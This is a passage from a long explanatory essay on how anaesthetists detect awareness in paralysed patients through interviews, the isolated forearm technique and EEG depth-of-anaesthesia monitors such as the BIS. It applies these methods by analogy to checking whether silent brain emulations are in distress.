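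Patients in these departments are more likely than surgical patients to be awake while paralysed. This is partly because paralysed patients cannot show pain or fear, and so commonly get less sedation and get it later, as Fuller, Driver and colleagues (2023) point out in *Awareness with paralysis and symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder*. Up to a quarter wait 50 minutes or more for sedation. The paralysing drug suxamethonium wears off in about five minutes, but rocuronium can last for up to 150. An operator could make the same mistake by assuming that a quiet emulation is comfortable, and the emulation's inability to show distress might not wear off as a drug does.

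*The ED-AWARENESS-2 Trial*, run by Fuller's group, is now testing whether making suxamethonium the default reduces awareness. According to its registry entry, it was still recruiting in spring 2026, with a target of 3,090 patients and the main data due in February 2027.

Mohr and colleagues studied 54 intensive care patients as doctors put in their breathing tubes. While paralysed, 25 had at least four minutes of brain readings in a range that suggested a risk of awareness. The team later interviewed 41 patients. One reported definite awareness and two reported possible awareness. The monitor may have given false alarms, or some patients may have been awake and forgotten it, and we cannot tell which from the interviews. Interviews also miss patients who die or are left with brain damage, and the emergency department studies excluded them.

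### Awareness that leaves no memory

Volunteers on a low dose of anaesthetic can hold a conversation and recognise a word they heard a few minutes earlier, but they cannot recall the word once the drug has worn off. The dose leaves perception and short-term memory working but stops a lasting memory from forming. Memory and wakefulness also depend partly on different receptors. The anaesthetic etomidate, for example, impairs memory through a type of receptor not involved in its sedative effect.

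Patients who recall nothing of surgery may still retain some memory of it. Researchers played words such as "tractor" to patients under anaesthesia and later asked them for the first word they could think of beginning with "tra-". The patients tended to choose the word they had heard, although they did not remember hearing it. This does not show that they were conscious, since the brain can process a word without awareness. But the scale NAP5 used to classify cases has three grades for patients who are conscious during surgery and recall nothing afterwards. In one of these grades, the patient later has nightmares or PTSD.

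A patient's having no memory of being awake during surgery is weak evidence that they were unconscious. Odor reports that up to 5% of patients tested during surgery squeeze a hand on request, while 0.1–0.2% of patients recall being awake. As a rough calculation, if both figures held for the same patients, interviews would identify at most 4% of those who had been awake. Learning that a patient remembers nothing would then lower the probability that they had been awake from 5% to about 4.8%.

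People who are paralysed without an anaesthetic can remember the experience. Scott Smith, who had himself paralysed in 1946, could still describe it thirty years later. How much we can learn from a patient who recalls nothing therefore depends on whether their memory was working at the time.

### Questioning a restored emulation

An operator could give a similar interview to an emulation of a person that has run for, say, an hour with its outputs disconnected. Before any reset, the operator would save the emulation's state and stop any input that might be causing harm. The operator would then connect a speech or text channel, test it with a harmless question, and ask about the past hour in the neutral style of the Brice interview. The operator could interview either the emulation itself or a copy started from the saved state.

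Unlike a patient, a copy of an emulation can be questioned at once, before a memory of waking up obscures earlier memories. If the operator saved the state every minute, a copy from any of those minutes could describe what had just happened, including things that would never have reached long-term memory. The operator could also ask one copy a neutral question and another a leading one. If only the second reported distress, the wording would be the likely cause. Agreement between copies would be weaker evidence than agreement between patients, because copies from the same state share any false memory it contains.

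An operator can also test whether the emulation's memory works. In *Detecting Awareness in Children*, researchers played anaesthetised children sounds from one of 24 randomly assigned discs and questioned them afterwards. The children knew only that they would have a hearing test, and the researchers asked parents not to mention the sounds. An operator could feed a randomly chosen word into the silent run. If the emulation later reports the word, it was able to take in and remember at least one event, so its statement that nothing unpleasant happened is some evidence that nothing did. If it does not report the word, its failure to recall anything else from the hour is little evidence of what happened.

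Some emulations could never recall distress when asked about it later. If a model keeps its connection strengths fixed, it may be unable to store anything that outlasts its ongoing activity, and it would then report remembering nothing of the past hour, however bad that hour had been. Questioning a copy within seconds might still reveal some distress.

Other emulations have no language. Lopez (2007) adapted the interview to the language and memory of children aged 6 to 16, but no rewording would let an emulated mouse answer. At most, its behaviour could show that it had learned to avoid something, which again requires a memory that functions.

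Interviewing an emulation also changes the state that the interview is meant to measure. An emulation that had no experiences while disconnected might start having them when the operator restores its inputs, and then mistake them for memories of the disconnected period. Some researchers think the dreams patients report after surgery arise this way, during recovery. If an emulation was distressed because it could not act or speak, being able to answer may relieve the distress. It might then truthfully say that it feels fine, so the interviewer has to ask how it felt before it could answer.

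The most serious objection to using copies is that each one may also suffer. A copy begins in the state the operator saved, so if the emulation was in distress at that moment, the copy will be too. Questioning 60 copies, one for each minute of the hour, for five minutes each would add five hours of experience to the original hour. Some of that experience might be as bad as the distress the operator was trying to detect, and deleting the copies afterwards would not undo it.

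It would be safer to first question the emulation that has already lived through the hour, and to make a copy only if its answers leave an important question unanswered. A saved state that nobody runs should experience nothing, so keeping one for later has little downside. Pandit and colleagues advise anaesthetists who suspect that a patient is awake to speak reassuringly to the patient and show that they understand what is wrong. An operator could do the same for an emulation. Before asking the first question, the operator could explain why the emulation could not speak and say that the problem is being fixed.

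## The isolated forearm technique, which leaves one hand free to answer

Interviewing patients after surgery can only reveal awareness that they remember. To detect awareness that they forget, someone has to question them during the operation, and paralysed patients need a way to answer. In 1977 the anaesthetist M. E. Tunstall described a method for women having caesarean sections under general anaesthesia. The anaesthetist inflates a cuff tightly around one arm before giving the paralysing drug, so that the drug never reaches that hand, and then asks the patient to squeeze with it.

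### How the test works

The University of Auckland's *ConsCIOUS2* gives the steps used in a recent international study of patients aged 18 to 40:

1. Before the operation, researchers confirm that the patient can follow the commands while awake.
2. The anaesthetist gives the anaesthetic, then inflates the cuff to 50 mmHg above the patient's systolic blood pressure (the peak pressure at each heartbeat). Blood can no longer enter the hand.
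3. The anaesthetist injects the paralysing drug through a drip in the other arm.
4. Just before the breathing tube goes in, a researcher says the patient's name and "squeeze my hand".
5. Within ten seconds of the tube passing the vocal cords, the researcher starts a longer series of commands, which takes up to two minutes. It includes harder ones, such as to squeeze twice if in pain.
6. A nerve stimulator, which makes muscles twitch with small electrical pulses, confirms that the hand is not paralysed. Without this check, a still hand would mean very little.
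7. After 20 minutes the anaesthetist lets the cuff down, and inflates it again before any further dose of the paralysing drug.

Anaesthetists disagree about how long the test can last. Halder, Juel and colleagues put the limit at about 20 minutes, because the arm then needs its blood supply back (*An experimental study of the effect of neuromuscular blockade on EEG-based measures*, 2026). Their six volunteers, who were paralysed while awake, could signal with the isolated hand only until the cuff came off. The cuff was already off when they received a sedative, so nobody could check whether they were still responsive.

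Russell and Wang (1995), in *Memory of intraoperative events*, had already objected to an editorial that, for this reason, called the technique unsuitable for long operations. Pandit (2025), in *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness*, explains that once the drug has bound to the muscles and the body has cleared the rest from the blood, the anaesthetist can release the cuff and the hand will keep working. The limit therefore matters most while a lot of the drug is still circulating.

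### How many patients answer

*Isolated forearm technique* (Linassi, Zanatta and colleagues, 2018) pooled 22 studies of adults. Of the 1,131 patients, 393 (34.8%) responded at some point between the start of the anaesthetic and the end of surgery. An earlier review by Sanders, Tononi and colleagues (2012) found a similar figure, a median of 37%.

Two studies of routine practice found much lower rates. In *Incidence of Connected Consciousness after Tracheal Intubation* (2017), 12 of 260 patients (4.6%) squeezed after the breathing tube went in, and five of the 12 squeezed again to report pain. None of the 253 patients questioned later remembered anything about the operation. In *Connected consciousness after tracheal intubation in young adults* (2022), Lennertz, Pryor and colleagues tested 338 people aged 18 to 40, and 37 (11%) responded. According to the University of Sydney's *During general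 anaesthesia, 1 in 10 people may be 'conscious' following intubation* (2022), nearly half of those 37 signalled pain. Nobody remembered the commands, although one participant clearly recalled the surgery.

The anaesthetic probably explains much of the difference. Two anaesthetists on Linassi's team, who did not know the results, judged 16 of the 34 drug regimens in the pooled studies to be light. Response rates varied widely between regimens. In one caesarean study, 47 of 50 women on one of the drugs responded, while in a study of gynaecological surgery none of 68 patients did. Patients on light regimens tended to respond more often, but the link was not statistically significant. In the studies that asked about memory, 6.2% of patients recalled the surgery, far more than interviews usually find. This also suggests that many of these anaesthetics were unusually light.

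Timing also affects how many responses a study counts. The two studies of routine practice counted responses in the few minutes after intubation, while Linassi and colleagues counted a response at any time. Some of the older studies gave commands very often. In *Awareness detection during Caesarean section under general anaesthesia using EEG spectrum analysis*, Gaitini, Vaida and colleagues gave 50 women commands every minute until the baby was born, so each woman had many chances to respond.

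Part of the difference between 4.6% and 11% comes from age. Responders in the 2017 study averaged 39 years old and the other patients 51, and Linassi and colleagues also found fewer responses among older patients. Lennertz and colleagues found that 13% of women and 6% of men responded. Some patients receive a single dose of anaesthetic, which wears off while they wait for the paralysing drug to take effect. Lennertz and colleagues also found that anaesthetists could cut the odds of a response by more than half by giving anaesthetic continuously until the tube was in.

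Linassi's total includes the 260 patients from the 2017 study. Without them, the share of responders rises to 44% (381 of 871). The pooled figure depends heavily on which anaesthetics researchers tested, so it is not a suitable starting probability that a silent emulation is aware.

### What a squeeze means

Pryor and Veselis (2017) described the technique as "Replicated, Relevant, and Unexplained" in the subtitle of *Isolated Forearm Test*. A patient who squeezes may be conscious in the ordinary sense, may be aware of the operation in a detached way that makes it bearable, or may be experiencing nothing.

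In a 2015 debate, Pandit, Russell and Wang disagreed about the first two possibilities. Pandit ranked responses on a scale from no movement to a movement that the patient starts to alert someone. He argued that each type of response reflects a different mental state, and that some of these states are acceptable during surgery even though the patient is partly awake. Russell and Wang replied that the types are not so distinct, and that reading too much into them could lead anaesthetists to miss patients who are aware. They considered it safest to treat the result as a yes or no.

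Pandit calls the detached state dysanaesthesia. A patient in this state would perceive events without being in pain or upset by them, and might feel that they were happening to someone else. According to Live Science's *Strange New State of Consciousness Could Exist, Researcher Says*, he based the idea partly on a study of 34 patients, a third of whom responded.

The pain answers count against this idea, at least in its simplest form. If responders were in a neutral state, few of them should report pain, but nearly half did in both studies of routine practice. A defender could reply that a detached patient may notice pain, and report it when asked, without minding it. Two squeezes for pain don't show whether the patient minds it. A further question, such as whether the patient wants more anaesthetic, might help.

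Pandit's best evidence is that patients rarely move the free hand unprompted. Someone who was fully awake and in agony would presumably wave it, but in the studies he reviewed, the only unprompted movements were random jerks, which occurred in about 11% of cases. Russell and Wang answer that the technique rules out higher levels of response. Pandit has since partly conceded this, noting that researchers give commands so often that patients have only brief gaps in which to move unprompted. An anaesthetic might also suppress a patient's initiative without relieving the distress.

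Tunstall kept one woman largely awake but paralysed throughout surgery and "conversed" with her through her free hand. Pandit notes that this would not be considered ethical now, but thinks that being able to move and hearing a reassuring voice protected her from psychological harm.

The lack of recall does not favour any of the three readings. A detached patient might have little reason to remember, and a patient without experience would have nothing to remember. But the anaesthetic could also make a fully conscious patient forget.

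The hand might respond without any conscious experience, since patients rehearse the command beforehand and people carry out many practised movements without paying attention. Lennertz and colleagues tested one version of this idea by mixing nonsense statements with the real commands. Thirteen patients squeezed after a command but not after nonsense, and four did the reverse. If the words had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the patients were probably responding to what the words meant. However, if random squeezes are as likely after a command as after nonsense, about four of the 13 also squeezed at random.

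The pain question is harder to answer automatically, because the patient has to understand a condition, check whether it applies and choose the right number of squeezes. In daily life we would accept such an answer as a report of pain, but it isn't proof, because nobody knows exactly how much language the brain can process without awareness.

Brain scans have not settled the question either. In *Correlates of connected consciousness assessed by the isolated forearm technique during anaesthesia*, Montupil, Alnagger and colleagues (2024) anaesthetised and paralysed 25 volunteers, then lowered the dose, applied a painful stimulus and asked yes-or-no questions. The ten volunteers who responded had stronger links between the brain networks for hearing and for movement than the other 15. Their thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, was also more strongly linked to the default mode network, a group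 of regions most active when people are not busy with an outside task. People who hear a question and squeeze in reply should have stronger links between hearing and movement whether or not they feel anything.

Russell and Wang's approach makes the most sense for someone checking for distress. If a patient answers the pain question correctly, acting on a false alarm usually means giving a little more anaesthetic than needed, while ignoring a real report could leave the patient in pain for the rest of the operation.

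### Whether paralysis itself wakes patients

By contrast, patients who have had no paralysing drug often jerk a limb or grimace when the surgeon cuts under a light anaesthetic, but none of the 300 such patients in two studies moved on command. In a 2025 paper, Pandit proposes that paralysis causes this difference by waking the brain up.

His explanation uses the idea of an efference copy. When something touches or hurts the body, lower parts of the nervous system start a movement and send the cortex a copy of the instruction. The cortex compares this copy with the sensations the movement produces. If they match, the cortex doesn't need to respond. If the muscles are paralysed, the expected sensations never arrive, and the cortex becomes more active to correct the mismatch. Pandit suggests that when one hand is free, the brain is aroused enough for the patient to understand a command, and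 the squeeze then reduces the mismatch. If both hands are paralysed, the arousal can build up until the patient is awake and terrified.

Pandit acknowledges that he fitted the theory to already known results and that it does not yet lead to a testable prediction. A simpler explanation for part of the pattern is that patients tested with the forearm technique know beforehand that someone will ask them to move a hand.

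If the theory is right, a brain emulation without a body would keep sending out commands and never receive the sensations that should follow. This could arouse or distress it even if nothing else were wrong. An operator could reduce the mismatch by simulating the missing sensations, or by removing the sensory signals that provoke the commands. Spinal anaesthesia, which blocks signals in both directions, leaves patients calm and somewhat sleepy.

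### What a missing squeeze cannot rule out

Pandit regards the absence of a response as the most useful result of the test. In his view, a patient who moves neither spontaneously nor after repeated commands is adequately anaesthetised, however low the dose. That may be a reasonable standard for surgery, but such a patient could still be having an experience, and could even be aware of the operation. A missing squeeze does not rule out:

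- **Dreams and other disconnected experiences.** *Decreased Thalamic Activity Is a Correlate for Disconnectedness during Anesthesia* describes interviews with volunteers who had stopped responding under one of several drugs. Experiences unrelated to the surroundings were reported by 4 of 11 on propofol, 5 of 11 on sevoflurane and 15 of 18 on dexmedetomidine.
- **A hand that cannot squeeze.** Linassi and colleagues warn that the test can miss aware patients if the forearm is very weak or if the anaesthetist has isolated the non-dominant arm.
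- **A response too small to notice.** *Computer vision detects covert voluntary facial movements in unresponsive brain injury patients* describes a program that found facial movements in response to commands in five patients whom clinicians had never seen follow one. Three of the five regained consciousness before leaving hospital. For the forearm test, Linassi and colleagues suggest recording the electrical activity of the muscles in both arms.
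- **Failure to hear or understand.** Someone can be in pain and unable to make sense of a sentence. The Auckland researchers accepted only patients who spoke English and could follow the commands while awake, but an anaesthetic may impair language before it removes pain.
- **Unwillingness or lack of initiative.** A frightened or confused patient may not cooperate. Scientific American's *Consciousness Is a Continuum, and Scientists Are Starting to Measure It* describes a way of testing whether sedated people can still act without a prompt, which a command cannot reveal.
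- **Awareness at another time.** A patient who does not respond after intubation may wake when the surgeon makes the first cut.

### Reserving an output in an emulation

Suppose a laboratory wants to run an emulation of a person for an hour without a body and with the neurons that command movement disconnected. The emulation could not speak or gesture. By analogy with the forearm technique, the laboratory could leave one output connected, such as the motor neurons that close the right hand, and count each burst of activity in them as a squeeze.

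The reserved output must be unaffected by whatever blocks the others. The cuff works because the drug acts where nerves meet muscles, so the brain can still send a command to the free hand. It would not help a patient whose brainstem injury had cut the nerve fibres higher up. Similarly, a reserved output would work if the laboratory had only disconnected the motor neurons, but not if it had also turned down activity in the motor cortex, or if a poorly fitted circuit prevented the emulation from starting any movement.

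The emulation also needs to hear the question. The laboratory could, for example, feed recorded speech into the model's auditory nerve. Without such input, a failure to squeeze would be uninformative.

A trial on the silent emulation might then go as follows:

1. **Practise first.** While the emulation can still speak, the operator explains what is about to happen and asks it to squeeze on command. If it responds to all of 30 commands, the operator can be about 95% confident that its true response rate in that condition is at least 90%, because a rate of 90% would produce 30 successes in a row only about 4% of the time.

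2. **Disconnect everything else and repeat the test.** The hand might depend on something that the laboratory has just removed, such as the sense of touch in the fingers. If the emulation stops responding at this point, the laboratory should fix the output before going further.

3. **Check the connection.** As the counterpart of a nerve stimulator, the operator activates the reserved motor neurons directly and makes sure that the program registers a squeeze. A second check at the end of the run would show whether the output had failed in the meantime.

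4. **Mix in control commands.** Some should be nonsense of the same length and tone as the real commands, and some should ask the emulation to keep its hand still. The operator can also ask for a random number of squeezes between one and four. A random response has a one in four chance of being right, so five correct answers in a row would happen by chance about once in 1,000 trials (1/4⁵ = 1/1,024).

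5. **Ask about distress.** The question should not be limited to pain, since many patients found being paralysed worse. The operator might ask for two squeezes if anything is unpleasant and one if nothing is, and later swap the numbers. Otherwise an emulation that tended to squeeze twice would seem to be suffering.

6. **Respond to the answer.** If the emulation signals distress, the operator should pause the run before looking for the cause. Anaesthetists can only deepen the anaesthetic and wait for it to work, but a pause takes effect at once.

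Emulations need a control that patients do not, because the program that translates neural activity into squeezes could generate the right answers itself, particularly if it was trained on examples of commands and correct responses. The operator can give the program commands together with neural activity recorded when nobody was asking anything. If it still produces correct squeezes, the answers are coming from the program, not the emulated brain.

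The output needs no cuff, so the 20-minute limit doesn't apply, and the operator can keep it open for the whole run and ask questions as often as Gaitini's team did. The questions must match the emulation's speed, so if the emulation runs much faster than real time, another program would have to ask them. The operator can also agree with the emulation on a signal, such as four quick squeezes, that it can give at any time. Patients hardly ever use the free hand unprompted, so an emulation's silence between questions would be weak evidence of comfort.

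A reserved output may also change how the emulation feels. If Pandit is right that being able to move calms the brain, an emulation with one working hand could be less distressed than the same emulation with none. A test that found the emulation comfortable with the output connected would then not show that it was comfortable without it, so the laboratory would have to keep the output connected in every run. This would also give the emulation a way to ask for help.

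### Words for a person, training for an animal

An emulation of an adult should have that person's vocabulary, provided the copy includes working language circuits. The operator could therefore explain the task in a sentence, and the emulation would need little practice. The operator could also invent questions during the run or change the meaning of a squeeze halfway through. A correct response to an instruction the emulation has never heard is good evidence that it is not just repeating a rehearsed habit.

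An emulated mouse would have to learn each response beforehand. A trainer could give a living mouse food for pressing a lever after a high tone and for keeping still after a low one. The low tone would serve the same purpose as the nonsense statements in Lennertz's study. After scanning the mouse's brain, the laboratory would reserve the neurons that control the pressing paw. The emulation should press at the right tone if the scan has captured the changes in connection strength that learning produced. A wiring diagram alone might miss them. The laboratory could instead train the emulation itself, but only if the model can learn.

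Suppose the emulated mouse receives the signals that a surface hot enough to hurt a living mouse would produce, and still presses after the high tone but not the low one. The operator would know that it can hear and act, but not whether the heat hurts. To ask about pain, the trainer would have to teach the living mouse to press one lever when it is in pain and another when it is comfortable, which means hurting it repeatedly. Even then, the mouse might learn to report the surface's heat instead of its pain. The trainer could check by pinching its tail, provided that pinching was not part of the training. If the mouse presses the pain lever, it has probably learned to report something more general than heat.

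The mouse's failure to press would be harder to interpret than a patient's failure to squeeze. The mouse might have stopped pressing because it was frightened or no longer wanted food, and nobody could have told it beforehand why its answer mattered.

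## Reading depth-of-anaesthesia monitors

Unlike the forearm test and the interview, a depth-of-anaesthesia monitor doesn't depend on an answer from the patient. The anaesthetist sticks a strip of electrodes to the patient's forehead, and the monitor turns the EEG into a number meant to show how deeply the patient is anaesthetised. An operator might want to calculate a similar number for a silent emulation from the activity of the copied brain. Existing monitors can give badly misleading readings when a patient is awake and paralysed, which is a reason for caution.

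The best-known of these numbers is the Bispectral Index (BIS). According to *Processed EEG for personalized dosing of anesthetics during general anesthesia*, the BIS monitor was approved for clinical use in 1996 and now leads the market. A value of 100 corresponds to the normal activity of a fully alert cortex and 0 to electrical silence (LITFL, *Bispectral Index (BIS) Monitoring*). The recommended range during general anaesthesia is 40 to 60.

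### How the monitor calculates the BIS

The manufacturer never fully disclosed the BIS algorithm. Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, tried to infer it from the records of 5,427 patients. Connor (2022), in *Open Reimplementation of the BIS Algorithms for Depth of Anesthesia*, recovered the program from a dismantled monitor and rewrote it. On EEG from 12 surgical patients, the rewritten version differed from the original by a quarter of a point on average. Connor also wrote a simplified 64-line version, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the original, compared with 0.997 for the full version.

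Schuller and Ly (2025), in *Counting the waves*, describe the main steps:

1. The monitor cuts the EEG into overlapping segments of about two seconds and discards any with obvious interference, such as eye blinks.

2. It breaks each segment down into waves of different frequencies and works out the power of each, which is proportional to the square of the wave's height. It then averages the results over the last 30 to 60 seconds.

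3. It compares the power in different frequency bands. Writing P(30–47) for the total power between 30 and 47 cycles per second (Hz), the three main ratios, in decibels, are:

   Beta Ratio = 10 log₁₀ [P(30–47) / P(11–20)]

   Normalised Gamma = 10 log₁₀ [P(40–47) / P(0.5–47)]

   Delta Ratio = 10 log₁₀ [P(0.5–4) / P(11–20)]

4. It rescales the Beta Ratio to run from about 55 to 104, and Normalised Gamma from about 20 to 105. If the rescaled Beta Ratio is the lower of the two, the monitor uses that. If Normalised Gamma is lower, the monitor blends them, and the Delta Ratio sets the proportions: the more slow waves there are, the more Normalised Gamma counts. It then compresses the result to fit the scale from 0 to 100.

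5. It corrects for burst suppression, a pattern in very deep anaesthesia in which the EEG goes flat between bursts of activity. The suppression ratio (SR) is the percentage of the last 63 seconds that was flat. Between 10% and 50%, it lowers the number slightly, to somewhere between 20 and 40. Above 50%, the band ratios no longer matter and BIS = 50 − SR/2. An EEG that is flat 80% of the time therefore scores 10.

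The full algorithm has more than ten ratios, and some of its steps depend on what the EEG looked like up to 20 minutes earlier. Connor found no sign that the score depends on the measure it is named after, the bispectral index, which describes how waves of different frequencies are related in their timing.

The method works as well as it does because propofol and the common anaesthetic gases strengthen slow waves and weaken fast ones, so the first two ratios fall as the patient loses consciousness. The developers chose the combination of ratios that best matched how people responded in their own studies, rather than deriving the ratios from a theory of consciousness. Ketamine and nitrous oxide change the EEG in other ways, so the number can be misleading when an anaesthetist uses either.

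The number is also a poor measure of distress. The electrodes pick up activity from the top few millimetres of the cortex beneath them. Emotion and the unpleasantness of pain depend partly on deeper structures, which influence that activity but produce no measurable signal of their own at the scalp. Schuller and Ly compare two unconscious patients with the same BIS in the low 20s, one on propofol alone and the other on a high dose of the gas sevoflurane. In response to surgery, the first patient would move and their blood pressure would rise sharply, while the second would lie still with little change.

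Forehead muscles also interfere with the reading, because the electrodes cannot separate their electrical activity (EMG) from the brain's. In someone who is awake, more than 90% of the power above 30 Hz comes from muscle. Suppose that a person's signal has equal power in the two bands of the Beta Ratio, which makes the ratio 0 decibels, and that muscle supplies 90% of the upper band and none of the lower. A paralysing drug would remove that 90% and lower the ratio to 10 log₁₀(0.1) = −10 decibels. An anaesthetic that increased the power between 11 and 20 Hz tenfold would cause the same drop, so the ratio alone cannot show which drug caused it.

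### The 40–60 range

In the original calibration study, volunteers received low doses of propofol, midazolam or isoflurane while researchers spoke to them. About 15% still responded at BIS values between 50 and 60. One person might stop responding at 75 while another still answered at 51. The researchers concluded only that someone below 50 is probably unconscious, which is a weaker claim than the 40–60 range suggests. The volunteers could also move, as is generally the case in studies that calibrate these devices from wakefulness to loss of consciousness.

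A BIS between 40 and 60 does not prove that a patient is properly anaesthetised, although most properly anaesthetised patients may well have a BIS in that range. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2*, an anaesthetist's commentary on the experiments described below, gives the example of a person in natural sleep, who may also have a BIS of 60 but would wake at the first touch of a scalpel.

Readings also depend on the monitor. When researchers replayed EEG recordings of inadequate anaesthesia to five different monitors, the readings differed by a clinically important margin in 70% of cases. Even two identical monitors on the same patient can give readings more than 10 points apart.

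### Whether monitoring prevents awareness

*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* counts at least six clinical trials in which BIS monitoring reduced awareness during surgery. One of the best known, B-Aware, compared it with routine care. Two later trials, B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL, found no advantage for the BIS. Gasnotes' *Problems with BIS* describes one comparison in which awareness was more common with BIS monitoring (0.66%) than with monitoring of exhaled anaesthetic gas (0.28%).

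The trials' results differ partly because they compared the BIS with different things. In B-Unaware and BAG-RECALL, the comparison group had an alarm that sounded if the concentration of anaesthetic gas in their breath fell too low. This alarm catches many of the mistakes that the BIS might catch, such as forgetting to turn the gas back on. These trials therefore show that the BIS is no better than a gas alarm, but leave open whether it is better than using neither. But a gas alarm doesn't help when the anaesthetist uses a propofol infusion instead of a gas.

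Chance also affects the results. If one or two patients in every thousand are aware, a trial of 2,000 patients will find only two to four cases, so one extra case in either group changes the result noticeably.

Even the favourable trials don't show that the BIS can recognise a patient who is already awake. A monitor can prevent awareness without doing this, if its reading rises as the drug wears off and prompts the anaesthetist to check the equipment before the patient wakes. In all three trials, the BIS missed some patients who were awake. One patient in B-Aware was fully aware and remembered it, although their BIS never rose above 55. There were three cases of awareness with values below 60 in B-Unaware, and five in BAG-RECALL.

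Schuller and Ly conclude that these monitors are useful as an extra alarm but not as a reason to reduce the dose. Someone looking for hidden awareness can use them similarly, investigating when the number is unexpectedly high but taking only weak reassurance from a low one.

### Volunteers paralysed while awake

The most direct way to test a monitor is to paralyse people without anaesthetising them and record its readings. Messner and colleagues did this in 2003 with three volunteers from their own team. The volunteers' BIS was 96 or 97 before the injection of suxamethonium, fell to minimum values between 9 and 64 during the paralysis, and recovered as their muscles did. The lowest of these values would normally indicate anaesthesia far deeper than surgery needs.

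The team tested only three people and used an early version of the BIS. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 1* notes that they also kept no record of the underlying EEG, so nobody could check afterwards whether the participants' brain activity had changed.

In a 2015 experiment, Peter Schuller and his colleagues repeated the test on ten anaesthesia professionals, giving them suxamethonium and later rocuronium. The team used two newer BIS monitors and a full 22-channel EEG, and a cuff kept the drugs out of one hand so that the volunteers could signal with it. After each drug, the BIS dropped to around 80, then fell sharply again several minutes later. The median value was 66 with suxamethonium and 73 with rocuronium, but the lowest readings on the two monitors were 44 and 47, and some volunteers spent several minutes below 60. The full EEG did not change, except that the traces of muscle activity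 and eye movements disappeared. The volunteers could think normally and afterwards recalled everything.

A monitor that detected distress should have reacted to the volunteers' anxiety, but paralysis pushed the BIS towards the range for anaesthesia.

The team had stored the EEG recordings, so they could play them to other monitors without paralysing anyone again. The GE Entropy monitor measures how evenly power is spread across frequencies. It gives two numbers, State Entropy for frequencies up to 32 Hz and Response Entropy for those up to 47 Hz. Its developers expected muscle activity to affect only Response Entropy. Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2023), in *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers*, found that both numbers fell to values typical of anaesthesia. State Entropy dropped below 60 in eight of nine trials with rocuronium and nine of ten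 with suxamethonium, and the numbers did not recover until the volunteers could move again.

The team played each recording 30 times, and the monitor did not always give the same result, mainly because the device runs through an internal cycle and the number depends on where in that cycle the recording starts. An operator can check any index used on emulations by giving it the same recording repeatedly.

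Schuller, Pretorius and Newbery (2025), in *Response of the Conox quantitative electroencephalographic monitor to neuromuscular block*, tested the Conox monitor, which gives one number, qCON, for the level of consciousness and another, qNOX, for how likely the patient is to respond to a painful stimulus. qCON fell below 60, the level that supposedly indicates anaesthesia, in 15 of 19 trials, and qNOX fell below 60 in 11. During paralysis, 42% of qCON values were below 60. The qNOX result matters for pain assessment because a low value could lead clinicians to think that a fully awake patient would not react to an incision.

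The three studies by Schuller's team all use recordings from the same ten people, so they are less independent than they look. They show that three different devices share a fault, but not how often it would occur in other people. Messner's volunteers are the only separate group, and there were fewer than ten of them.

In *The Influence of Electromyographic on Electroencephalogram-Based Monitoring*, Lichtenfeld, Kratzer and colleagues (2024) took EEG from patients who were both anaesthetised and paralysed, and added muscle activity recorded from the forearms of 18 healthy volunteers. Activity recorded while the volunteers gripped something raised the readings on all three makes of monitor. Activity from a relaxed arm raised the BIS and qCON, but not the two Entropy values. The EEG was the same throughout, so only the added muscle activity could have caused the rise.

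### Whether the BIS uses muscle activity by design

Messner and Schuller both concluded that muscle activity is a substantial part of what the BIS measures. Halder and colleagues write that the BIS and Entropy algorithms explicitly include it. *Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* disagrees, because Connor's reconstruction of the program does not appear to use muscle activity deliberately. Anaesthetists have often regarded muscle activity as interference that makes the BIS too high. If that is right, a paralysing drug should make the number more accurate.

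Both sides can be partly right, because the formulas contain no separate term for muscle but depend heavily on frequencies above 30 Hz, where muscle supplies most of a waking person's signal. The developers looked for features of the signal that separated responsive people from unresponsive ones. If the responsive people also had tense foreheads, the developers would have favoured those frequencies even if they didn't know why. Paralysis removes the muscle signal, so the monitor can give a low reading for a paralysed patient who is awake, whether or not the developers meant to measure muscle.

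*Paralyzed while awake. Part 2* also argues that the BIS must distinguish waking from unconscious patients to some extent, since it reduced awareness in trials that allowed paralysing drugs. This is reasonable, and the 2015 figures support it. The median values of 66 and 73 are too low for someone who is awake, but they are above 60, so an anaesthetist following the usual range would often have noticed something wrong. The anaesthetist could still miss awareness during the minutes when the value falls below 60.

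Some experiments found that paralysing drugs barely changed the BIS. In two of them, the patients or volunteers were already on propofol, with BIS values between 40 and 50. Their muscles would have been producing little activity by then, so a paralysing drug had little to remove. But in *The influence of neuromuscular blockade on phase lag entropy and bispectral index*, the average BIS of 22 more lightly sedated patients fell from the mid-60s to about 51 once they were fully paralysed. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because the researchers selected patients whose BIS started above 60, and unusually high readings tend to drop by themselves.

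Another possible explanation is what Kim, Ahn and colleagues (2019), in *Effects of neuromuscular blockade reversal on bispectral index and frontal electromyogram*, call the afferentation theory. Stretch receptors in muscles send signals that help keep the brain aroused. A paralysing drug would reduce those signals, so a lower BIS might reflect a real change in the brain. This is the reverse of Pandit's theory that paralysis wakes the brain. The afferentation theory may apply to some sedated patients, but it is a poor explanation for Schuller's volunteers, whose EEG still showed a waking pattern, and it cannot explain Lichtenfeld's results.

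### Testing three states instead of two

Researchers have proposed hundreds of EEG measures of consciousness besides the commercial indices. They usually test a measure by comparing people who are awake with people who are asleep or anaesthetised. Halder and colleagues added the state that such comparisons leave out. Their six volunteers had their EEG recorded while:

- awake and able to move
- awake but paralysed with the drug cisatracurium
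- deeply sedated with propofol and still paralysed

The volunteers rested with their eyes closed in all three states. The researchers took two minutes of EEG from each state and cut each recording into 47 overlapping five-second segments. They then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, to tell the first state from the third. They trained it on segments from five volunteers and tested it on segments from the sixth, repeating this until each volunteer had been the one tested. The training data included nothing from the awake-paralysed state.

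The table gives the share of segments that it classified correctly with each measure.

| Measure | Awake, able to move | Awake, paralysed | Sedated, paralysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempel-Ziv complexity, all frequencies | 98% | 0% | 100% |
| Gamma power (26–45 Hz) | 100% | 1% | 96% |
| Spectral slope, 20–40 Hz | 100% | 15% | 98% |
| Connectivity (8–12 Hz) | 85% | 20% | 94% |
| Beta power (13–26 Hz) | 99% | 33% | 96% |
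| Spectral slope, 1–20 Hz | 89% | 80% | 96% |
| Alpha power (8–13 Hz) | 98% | 93% | 93% |

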